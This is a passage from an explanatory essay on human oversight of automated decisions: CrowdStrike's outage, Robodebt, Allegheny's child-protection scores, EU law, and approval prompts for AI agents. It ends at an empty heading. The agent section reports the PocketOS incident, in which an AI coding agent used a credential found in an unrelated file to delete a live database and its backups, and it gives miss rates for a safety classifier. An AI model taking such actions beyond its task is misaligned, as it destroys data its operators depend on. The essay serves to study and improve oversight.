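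De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that proofs of program correctness would never deserve the trust people place in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, and use the result elsewhere. Nobody would do this with a program's proof, which is long and very dull. They imagined a programmer whose computer displays the message "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the program meets its specification, but not how reliable it is or what happens outside that specification. The proof also doesn't cover the step in which somebody turned an informal need into the specification.

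They added that a proof is useful only if people write the program and the specification independently. In practice, people often change each to fit the other. CrowdStrike's check had a similar weakness. Its engineers wrote patterns on a screen generated from the definition file, and the validator then compared the patterns with the same file, so it could catch an engineer's slip but not a false statement in the file.

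De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system is provably right remove its other protections, so that any failure is enormous. They cited the designers of the programming language Euclid, who made no special provision for errors during operation because they expected people to verify every program. CrowdStrike's sensor did not check that an input existed before trying to read it. The company doesn't say why. Its engineers may have relied on the validator, or they may not have thought of adding the check.

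Several readers replied in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer accepted that nobody can prove that a specification is what users want. A verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out. But he thought it was still worth proving that a program meets its specification. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, was more sceptical. He pointed out that a computer can check a program only against a machine-readable specification, and people make the same kinds of mistakes in writing these as in writing programs. The check therefore shows only that two versions of the specification agree.

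The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can settle questions about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but can never guarantee what happens when a program runs, because that depends on a physical machine, and people learn how machines behave from experience. Ardis, Basili and colleagues accused him in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) of attacking a straw man, saying that researchers did not claim proofs gave an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that some had written as if they did. He denied calling verification useless, but said people should not pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance.

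The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) points out that all applied mathematics uses a model that may not fit the world, and that engineers benefit from it anyway. The mistake is to forget that the model differs from what it represents. Barwise also reports a more modest defence of proofs by John Dobson and Brian Randell, who thought a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

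CrowdStrike's experience supports this modest defence. After the outage, the company changed the tool that builds the sensor so that it checks the number of inputs for every type of pattern. The tool found no other type with the wrong number on any operating system. This ruled out the same mistake in all of them at once, which no amount of ordinary use could have done. A simple count would also have found the original fault, which testing missed, although De Millo and colleagues had said in their reply to the letters that there was no objective evidence that proofs were as effective as even informal testing.

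Fetzer's argument about physical machines matters less here, because the computers followed their instructions exactly. The mismatch was between two pieces of text, which a program can compare. But the new check's specification covers only the number of inputs, so the check would still pass if the code put the wrong information in input 21.

### Six fixes

CrowdStrike announced many changes, and the table shows what the main ones would probably have done about this fault.

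| Change | Who or what acts | Probable effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the inputs when building the sensor | Software | Stops the faulty sensor before its release in February |
| Test every field with a specific value | Software | Reveals the crash during development |
| Validator refuses patterns that use more inputs than the sensor supplies | Software | Blocks the July update |
| Sensor refuses to read past the end of its list | Software | Prevents the crash |
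| Release updates in stages | Software and people | Limits the crash to the first computers |
| Customers choose when and where to install updates | People | Spares those who wait |

The company also began testing each new pattern before release and hired two outside firms to review its code and procedures. Meyers told Congress that these changes meant "a lot more oversight", according to CRN. But the first four changes in the table are automatic checks aimed at much the same mistake. Any one of them would probably have prevented the outage, and even together they would do little to stop an update with an unrelated fault.

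### Staged release as a form of oversight

In a staged release, an update goes first to a few computers, and to more only if those keep working, so nobody has to predict what might go wrong. Because the July update crashed a computer the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, the first group would probably have revealed the problem quickly. About 85,000 computers would have crashed if that group had contained 1% of the 8.5 million devices, but customers might never have noticed if it had contained only CrowdStrike's own test machines.

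Releasing an update in stages helps with two of the five jobs of oversight: watching for what the rules don't cover, and stopping an action that is already under way. It gives people time to act, as the slow pace of selling did at Citigroup. But someone still has to check the first computers that receive the update and have the authority to stop the release. CrowdStrike says it collects data from each group before sending an update to the next, or withdraws the update if there are problems, but it does not say who makes that decision.

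If software decides whether an update moves to the next stage, each stage is another automatic check with a threshold, such as a maximum number of crashes. That would have worked very well in July. It might miss an update that caused no crashes but stopped the sensor from noticing attacks, because the data could look normal. If people decide, they may soon stop paying attention. With 12 updates a day and four decisions for each, they would make 48 daily decisions, nearly all about harmless updates. A sensible compromise is to let software stop updates that cause crashes, and have people investigate odd results and a sample of the updates that seem fine.

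Staging also delays protection against new attacks. Suppose CrowdStrike had released 10 updates a day for ten years, about 36,500 in total, and only one had caused serious harm, costing $5.4 billion. Staging that prevented nearly all of that loss would have been worthwhile if the delay cost all customers together less than about $148,000 per update. The figure is rough, but it shows that a short delay is much easier to justify than a long one. An hour's delay would have been enough to expose the July fault.

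Customers can now make part of this decision themselves. A hospital can try an update on a few office computers before allowing it on those in operating theatres, and it knows far better than CrowdStrike which of its machines must not fail. However, customers know less than CrowdStrike about the update itself, so the company promised them release notes. Waiting too long is also dangerous. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that a sensor loses effectiveness over time while its updates are paused.

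### Which side the fixes support

Supporters of automatic checks can point to the first four changes. A person reading the definition file and the code could easily miss the difference between 21 and 20, while software counts reliably. The definition file also helped after the crash, because investigators could compare it with the code and see exactly where the two disagreed.

Critics can point out that CrowdStrike already had an automatic check, and that trusting it helped persuade the company to release the update without first trying it on a few computers. They can also cite customer control over updates as support for their view, because it gives the decision to people outside the company who have no reason to trust its validator.

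The critics explain convincingly how the outage happened, but their explanation does not justify having fewer checks. Without the validator, CrowdStrike would have needed another way to catch ordinary mistakes in thousands of updates a year. The better objection is to skipping a trial on real machines because an update passed the validator. Such a trial can reveal mistakes that nobody has thought to write a check for. On 19 July, the day of the outage, CrowdStrike developed the check that counts inputs, so cost or difficulty was probably not the reason it had lacked one.

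## Welfare debts in Australia and child-protection scores in Pennsylvania

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update quickly because the damage was obvious. The Australian government used a faulty rule to demand money from welfare recipients for four years, despite complaints from the people it pursued. Australians called the scheme Robodebt, and officials designed it to need as few staff as possible. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the child-protection agency gave its staff a computer-generated score but left most decisions to them. Some of the scores were wrong, which allowed researchers to study how staff had responded to them.

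### How income averaging creates a debt

Australian benefits for students and people looking for work depend on what a person earns each fortnight. A recipient can earn a small amount without losing any benefit, and above that the benefit falls as earnings rise. Recipients declared their own earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS). Employers separately reported to the tax office what they had paid each person, often as a single total for the year.

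Robodebt compared the two records. If they differed and the recipient did not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's total equally among the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit.

Suppose a woman works from July to December for 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight, then loses her job and claims a benefit from January to June. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so the tax office records earnings of $26,000. Under a simplified version of the real benefit rules, the full benefit is $550 a fortnight, and a recipient can earn $150 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

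| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging says she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $550 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | None | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not relevant, as she made no claim | $125 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,525, and a 10% penalty brings it to about $6,078. She owes nothing.

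The same calculation would be correct for a man who earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid it while claiming the full benefit from January to June. He would owe $5,525. The tax office has the same total for both people, so no calculation from that total alone can distinguish them.

More accurate dates of employment would clear the woman but not everyone. A casual worker might earn $2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, and report both correctly. He would receive no benefit for the first fortnight and $550 for the second. Averaging his income would put his entitlement at $125 for each fortnight, so he would appear to owe $300.

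Uneven earnings are common among people who need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because the academic year and the tax year start and end at different times. The law also required DHS to use a person's actual income in each fortnight. A lawyer quoted in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* explains that officials had to be satisfied that someone was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure could not show.

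### Who had to prove the debt

For years before Robodebt, DHS compared tax and welfare records but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment seemed most likely. An officer read the file and asked the recipient about the mismatch. If that did not settle it, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The Royal Commission into Robodebt describes this procedure in its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

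Under Robodebt, DHS sent recipients their employer's income figure and told them to explain any difference online. If they did not, DHS treated the averaged income as proof of a debt. It could then take money from their current benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors.

The new procedure moved the burden of proof from DHS to the recipient. Some of the debts concerned income from five years earlier, although DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. DHS sent letters to the addresses on its files, but many former recipients had moved. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS could expect to average the incomes of most of the people it wrote to.

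Answering did not always help. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's total because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that DHS would then average it. DHS had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

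Thiokol's engineers faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof before the Challenger launch, but they at least had the data. DHS could legally require employers to provide payslips, while a former waiter could only ask an old boss for them.

The change also shifted the burden of mistakes from DHS to recipients. When officers investigated each mismatch, a weak case took them several hours, so DHS had a reason to choose its cases carefully. Once the software could demand repayment by itself, a weak case took DHS almost no work, and the recipient had to disprove the debt. An agency in that position will probably make too many demands even if its staff mean well.

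More staff would not have solved this unless they had investigated. In 2015 DHS employees ran a version of the scheme manually, but they too relied on the employer's figure when a recipient did not respond. Employees who follow that rule create the same false debts as a computer, but more slowly. A lawful scheme could have been largely automatic if employers had reported earnings for each fortnight. Robodebt is therefore better evidence against removing the investigation than against fixed rules in general.

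### Four years of warnings

DHS had identified 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years, or about 289,000 a year. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its staff used to review in a year. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. But staff had already reviewed the most promising files from the three financial years and had probably found most of the overpaid money.

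Several people and institutions could have stopped the scheme:

- In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the way DHS assessed income would not change.
- In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported technical problems but accepted DHS's rules as an accurate statement of law and policy. He had asked about the legal basis for averaging, but left the question out of his report after assurances from officials.
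- Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. DHS corrected those cases and kept using averaging on everyone else.
- In August 2018 a law firm advised DSS in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it.

The Ombudsman's report did harm because ministers cited it for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful. Like the pass from CrowdStrike's validator, it gave people false confidence. The tribunal's members understood the problem but could correct only the cases that came before them. Someone at DHS still had to revise the rule, and the tribunal's decisions were easier to ignore because they were unpublished.

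Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. In November the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone, and the court declared in one of the cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

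In her July 2023 report, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that officials had acted dishonestly to hide its lack of a legal basis. She also found that the evidence of welfare fraud was minuscule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with automated decisions. It recommended that agencies publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider giving some body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness as well as technical accuracy.

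Holmes also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, the commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one had intentionally misled officers preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, and did not refer anyone to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence.

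Victims received about $112 million in 2022 from an earlier settlement of their class action, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Their lawyers appealed, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of $3,800 each. The article puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the savings it had hoped for.

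### A score for each call

In Allegheny County, people who suspect someone is neglecting or abusing a child can call a hotline. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which means the county will investigate. Until August 2016, workers based this decision on the call and on public records about the family, which could contain hundreds of items. That month the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which summarises the records in a score from 1 to 20.

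*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the Pennsylvania child-protection tool produces its scores. One statistical model estimates the probability that the county will take a child into care after an investigation, and another estimates the probability that someone will call about the child again. The tool converts each probability into a rank from 1 to 20. The score shown to the worker is the highest rank that any child in the case received from either model, so a larger family has more chances of getting a high score.

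If any child scores 18 or more for risk of being taken into care, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor waives the requirement. The score is a rank, so a threshold of 18 covers roughly the top 15% of children in the data used to set the scale. It does not give the probability of harm, so the threshold alone does not imply how much worse it is to miss a case than to investigate unnecessarily.

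In Allegheny County, a high score leads to an investigation, whereas DHS in Australia used averaged incomes instead of investigating. A wrong score can still do serious harm, by sending an investigator to a family that doesn't need one or by leaving a child in danger. But a social worker visits the family before the county decides whether to open a case.

### What call workers did with wrong scores

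Some time after the county began using the tool, it discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros in place of real information about families. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran the model again on corrected data and compared each new score with the one the worker had seen. A few of the differences were not errors, because information about a family can change after a call. Most of the scores that workers saw were right or nearly right.

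The study covers 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction. It leaves out calls that the law required the county to investigate, such as those about sexual abuse, because workers had no choice about them.

Workers paid attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, probably because it lacked the resources to investigate more, but the mix of cases changed. Among cases that the corrected model placed above the mandatory limit, the share that workers screened in for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

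Workers and their supervisors also set the mandatory label aside about one time in three. Workers screened in 66% of the cases that carried the label when they saw them, and 57% of those in which the label was wrong.

That last figure, 57%, is hard to interpret because workers might have screened in some of those families without the label. The county investigated 45% of all cases, and a family whose correct score was 17 might well have needed an investigation. The study can't show how many of these decisions the label changed, but it does show that workers were less likely to go along with a wrong label than with labels in general.

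The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Cases that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed score for being taken into care was more than 12 points too low.

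Later outcomes support the workers' choices. Among the cases they screened in with scores of 11 to 15, social workers went on to provide services more than half the time when the score was too low, but only 15% of the time in the other cases.

Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they screened in these cases about as often as cases that had correctly received the same score. This may be because these errors were harder to notice. If the tool missed a parent's long history with the county, the worker could still see that history in the records, but a reason to doubt a high score would often have been the absence of something.

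The workers may not have known that any score was wrong. They may have read the records, listened to the caller and decided for themselves, which would have helped the children as much as spotting the error. Skitka's students often failed to check for themselves when their aid gave no prompt. They could wait for one, whereas a call worker had to make a decision about every case.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest other reasons for the workers' success. The workers still had access to the original records and time to read them, and they had learned to do the job without a score. The tool's lack of explanations for its scores might also have helped, because a convenient summary could have discouraged workers from reading the records themselves.

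Nobody tested these explanations separately. The second should worry the county because workers hired after 2016 have always had a score. Bainbridge would have expected them to be worse at judging a case without one, but the study ends in December 2017, too early to show whether she was right.

The tool itself also seems to have helped. Before its introduction, 63% of investigations ended without the county providing services or connecting the family to an open case. Afterwards, 56% did, although something else could have caused part of this improvement.

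### Racial disparities

A score based on public records can be unfair even when the software works correctly. Families who have relied on public services have longer records, and earlier decisions by police and social workers affect what those records contain.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the tool had worsened racial disparities in screening. After its introduction, the share of Black children whom workers screened in fell slightly, and the share of white children rose slightly. Among cases above the mandatory limit, the screen-in rate rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children. The researchers also found no link between neighbourhood poverty and workers' willingness to screen in these high-scoring cases.

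*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers a longer period, drawing on four years of the county's decisions and interviews with call workers. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Workers said they considered the whole situation and allowed for things the algorithm handled badly.

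The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the 20% figure applies to a policy that nobody adopted. It is still a useful warning to any agency considering removing its workers to save money. A smaller gap is also not necessarily better, because workers could reduce it by leaving some children in danger. Cheng and colleagues found that the workers' effect on accuracy was less clear than their effect on disparities.

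Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan compared outcomes with and without the tool and reported that it had narrowed racial gaps at later stages, including the removal of children from their homes. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped design the tool, so an independent check of this result would be useful. The result is compatible with the work by Cheng and colleagues, because workers using the tool could produce smaller disparities than either workers without it or the tool alone.

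### When has a person made the decision?

An agency can put a person at the end of an automatic process without giving that person any real say. Lawmakers who want people to make important decisions therefore need a way to tell whether people are actually making them.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, for example when a law allows the decision and protects the person's interests. European data protection authorities have said that an organisation can't avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

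The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it explained its method in general terms only. The company argued that it had only supplied information, and that the lender had made the decision.

The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that the law would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The woman could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

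EU law does not apply in Pennsylvania or Australia, but the two cases show how the test might work. Allegheny's workers set aside a third of the mandatory labels, so they relied on the tool much less than the German lenders relied on SCHUFA. Robodebt gives the opposite result, because if a recipient did not reply, the averaged income determined the debt and no official considered whether that figure was right.

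The Court did not say how much reliance is too much, and this can't be judged from the rate of agreement alone. A loan officer who agrees with 99% of scores may never think about them, or may think carefully and find that nearly all are right. The officer's response to wrong scores is more informative. If the officer follows them as often as correct ones, despite having other evidence, the score in effect determines the decision. The Allegheny error was useful to researchers because it let them test this, and a regulator could look for the same evidence elsewhere.

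The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates AI systems before anyone uses them. Article 14 requires the companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

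These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems built for public authorities that are already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

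Article 14 would probably not have applied to Robodebt. The Act's introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and dividing an annual income by 26 is such a rule. But the GDPR's restriction applies to automated decisions however simple the software. A government that wants to prevent another Robodebt should therefore not rely mainly on laws about AI.

Article 14 also requires companies to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this will be hard to enforce, and that making companies responsible for awareness does not do enough about causes such as a system's design and the conditions in which people use it. Training had a limited effect in Skitka's experiments, which supports this concern.

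### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

The American researcher Ben Green thinks laws of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that staff keep their discretion, and others require staff involvement to be "meaningful".

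Green reviews research on how people use algorithms and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often cannot tell which is which. He then argues that the policies make faulty algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by pointing out that a person has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame that person.

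He wants governments to replace this approach with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public, or its representatives, would have to approve the plan before the agency could proceed.

Green is right that a reviewer can serve as an excuse. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns against scapegoating reviewers, because many failures result from technical choices they do not control. Green quotes Allegheny County's assurances that its staff keep their discretion, which is the kind of promise he distrusts.

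But the Allegheny results are good evidence against the first step of his argument. The county's promise largely held. Workers used the score and still caught many cases where it was too low, in an ordinary workplace where mistakes had serious consequences. Results from one county can't refute a large body of research, but they do show that people can provide useful oversight under good conditions.

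In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) agree that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process carelessly, but argue that correcting errors is only one reason to have a person there. Someone may also be needed to keep the process going when the software fails, to explain and justify a decision, to treat the people affected with dignity, or to take responsibility. Lawmakers should decide which of these they want and then regulate the whole arrangement, including the software, the person and their working conditions.

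This reply fits Robodebt well. Many recipients could not understand how DHS had calculated their debts, because the notices did not explain it. An employee on the telephone might have had no power to change the rule, but could have told a caller which payslips to look for. That help might have spared some people from paying money they did not owe. The scheme would still have been unlawful, though, and the help could have made it look more reasonable, which is what Green fears.

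Robodebt also poses a problem for Green's own proposal for institutional oversight. Cabinet approved the scheme, the Ombudsman investigated it and a tribunal reviewed individual debts, so Australia already had considerable oversight of this kind. But Cabinet did not see the legal warning, and the Ombudsman received misleading answers. His report then made Robodebt look more legitimate than it was, which is the effect Green expects from a powerless human reviewer. Institutional review works only if the reviewers can get evidence from someone other than the agency seeking approval.

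Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and wants democratic institutions designed with that in mind. Gaube and colleagues add that human oversight is only one layer of protection and can't deal with every risk, so an agency should not use oversight to justify a system that is unsafe without it.

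Green and his critics would both require an agency to consider how people and software will work together. Green's demand for evidence in advance is practical. Allegheny could give its newer workers a set of old cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw no score. DHS could have tested averaging even more easily, by obtaining payslips for a few hundred people and checking whether the debts were real. It ran pilots in 2015 but introduced the scheme nationally before anyone had properly evaluated them.

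## Fixed rules and approval prompts for AI agents

Call workers in Allegheny County had time to read a family's records before deciding whether to investigate, but a person supervising an AI agent may have to answer hundreds of approval requests in one session. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that can also take actions such as editing files or sending messages. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* distinguishes the model, which proposes an action, from the "harness", the software that carries it out or refuses it, and from the environment, such as a company's computers, where the action takes effect.

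People who run agents can write instructions for the model, but the model may not follow them. In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, a programmer's account of building a personal assistant, Lambert (2026) points out that an instruction competes with everything the model learned in training and may drop out of a long conversation. He therefore puts the important rules in the harness, the software around the model. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose the same for whole applications. Developers would write down everything the application may do, and separate software would enforce those limits without relying on "any individual agent's self-restraint". Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of some of the main parts.

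Operators commonly use four kinds of fixed rule:

- A list of allowed actions. An agent might be free to read any file in a project but not to send email.
- Typed arguments. The agent fills in named fields instead of writing a free-form command, so software can check each field. The service that receives the request can also confirm who sent it and keep a record.
- Spending limits, on money or computing time.
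- Separate test and live systems. Each has its own credentials, the passwords that programs use, so a mistake on the test system can't reach customers' data.

The second safeguard is an approval prompt. The harness pauses before an action and asks a person to approve or reject it. Operators combine the two because a person can judge whether an action is what they wanted, even if nobody thought to write a rule for it, and rules spare that person from having to judge every action.

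### A request to delete a database

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free space on a company's test system. The agent proposes to delete a database called "orders-old". The agent's credential works only on the test system, and a rule allows a deletion only if another machine has a backup less than a day old. The engineer then sees a prompt with the name of the database and two buttons.

| Question | Fixed rules | Engineer reading the prompt |
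| --- | --- | --- |
| May the agent delete databases? | The list of allowed actions settles it | Has nothing to add |
| Is this the test system? | The credential settles it | Knows only what the prompt says |
| Is there a recent backup elsewhere? | Software can check its date and location | Can't tell unless the prompt mentions it |
| Is this the database the engineer meant? | Can't tell | Can tell from a familiar name |
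| Does anyone else need it? | Can't tell | Can't tell without asking around |

Neither safeguard covers the last question. If a colleague were using "orders-old" to investigate a customer's complaint, the deletion would still pass every rule, and the engineer would recognise the name and approve it. The company could give every database a named owner and require the owner's consent to delete it, but someone would have to think of that beforehand.

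The backup rule helps even with mistakes nobody foresaw, because it makes them cheaper. Suppose a lost database costs 100,000 dollars, restoring one from a backup costs 500, and each prompt takes 5 dollars of the engineer's time. If the engineer would catch every mistake, the threshold formula makes asking worthwhile without a backup when more than about one deletion in 20,000 is a mistake. With a backup, asking is worthwhile only when more than about one in 100 is. A company that makes actions reversible can therefore ask for approval much less often.

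### The PocketOS deletion in April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it, through one request to Railway, the company that hosted them.

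The agent had been doing a routine task on the test system when a credential didn't work. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a different credential it had found in an unrelated file. That credential was meant for adding and removing web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, and the facts support him. A credential limited to web addresses or to the test system would have stopped the deletion. Railway required no confirmation before deleting a volume, so no person had a chance to object. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one request destroyed both.

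PocketOS probably shared some of the responsibility, because a powerful credential was in a file that the agent could read, though its staff may not have known how powerful the credential was. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the accident disrupted the business for 30 hours and that PocketOS later recovered its data.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what led to its actions. The list does suggest that the model had been given suitable rules as text, but no software enforced them.

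Lambert thinks a control like his own would have prevented the accident. His harness treats every tool as able to change data unless it is labeled read-only, and holds each change until he confirms it. His approval covers only that exact request and expires after ten minutes. The drawback is that his assistant can't change any data while he is away.

A confirmation prompt would probably have worked at PocketOS if it had warned that the agent was about to delete the live database and its backups. A prompt that showed only a technical command and a volume ID might not have, especially if it was the fiftieth that afternoon. The confirmation would also have had to cover every route by which the agent could reach Railway. A credential that can't delete live data doesn't depend on someone reading a prompt carefully, and it blocks the deletion whichever route the agent uses.

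### How people answer approval prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give users enough information. At least six reports involved both problems.

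The prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even a very attentive person couldn't make a good decision from them. A short command can start a long script, and a user who approves the command also approves everything in the script. These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report the times they read a prompt and rejected a bad action.

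Developers who review code carefully often approve some actions casually. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Perhaps they saw the code as their own work and the prompts as interruptions. They may also have expected to find any problem later, which is reasonable for a badly written function but not for a deleted database.

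Worrying about the risks did not make developers more careful. More than 60% were very or extremely concerned about each of several dangers, including unsafe commands and leaked passwords, and 73% knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents. Those who knew of one were, if anything, more likely to approve actions without close review. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but after a statistical adjustment, the odds of approving without close review were still about 2.8 times as high among developers who knew of a problem (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). The developers were describing their own habits, and the survey did not test how many dangerous actions they would catch. The result still fits Skitka's experiments, in which students relied on an automated aid despite doubting it.

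Fixed rules can make human approval more effective by removing the requests that don't need it. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, two of them dangerous. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each needs 100 minutes. If rules allow 180 harmless requests automatically, the reviewer can spend the same 100 minutes on the other 20, or five minutes on each. Dangerous requests also rise from 1% to 10% of those the reviewer sees.

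That increase should help, because people are more likely to miss targets when they are rare. If a rule allows a harmful action by mistake, nobody will look at that action, so an organisation should examine a random sample of the automatically allowed actions.

Some developers now use a second AI model to answer approval prompts. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes how this works in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In "auto mode", the agent can freely read and edit files within a project, while the second model, a classifier, allows or refuses its commands to the operating system. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the results of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic reports that the classifier misses 17% of real "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted.

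Replacing a person with this classifier would reduce misses only if the person caught fewer than 83% of the same actions. Someone who approves most requests without reading them would catch far fewer, but a careful engineer with ten requests a day might catch more. An auditor can also read a fixed rule such as "no deletions on the live system" and object to it, but has to test a classifier to find out which actions it catches.

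*Shall We Approve?* proposes improving approval decisions by showing the approver a command's effects. Its system, Caper, records what a command does to files and the network, and condenses the record by about 99% into a report for an AI approver. Caper had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes of seven systems on both sets of test tasks. The same kind of report might help human approvers, who complain that they see commands without their effects, but the experiment did not include them.

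Another system, GoEx, lets the agent act first and relies on undoing the action if a person later objects. The person can then judge the actual result instead of having to predict it. This works for file edits but not for emails, which can't be reversed once sent.

### How much should people approve?

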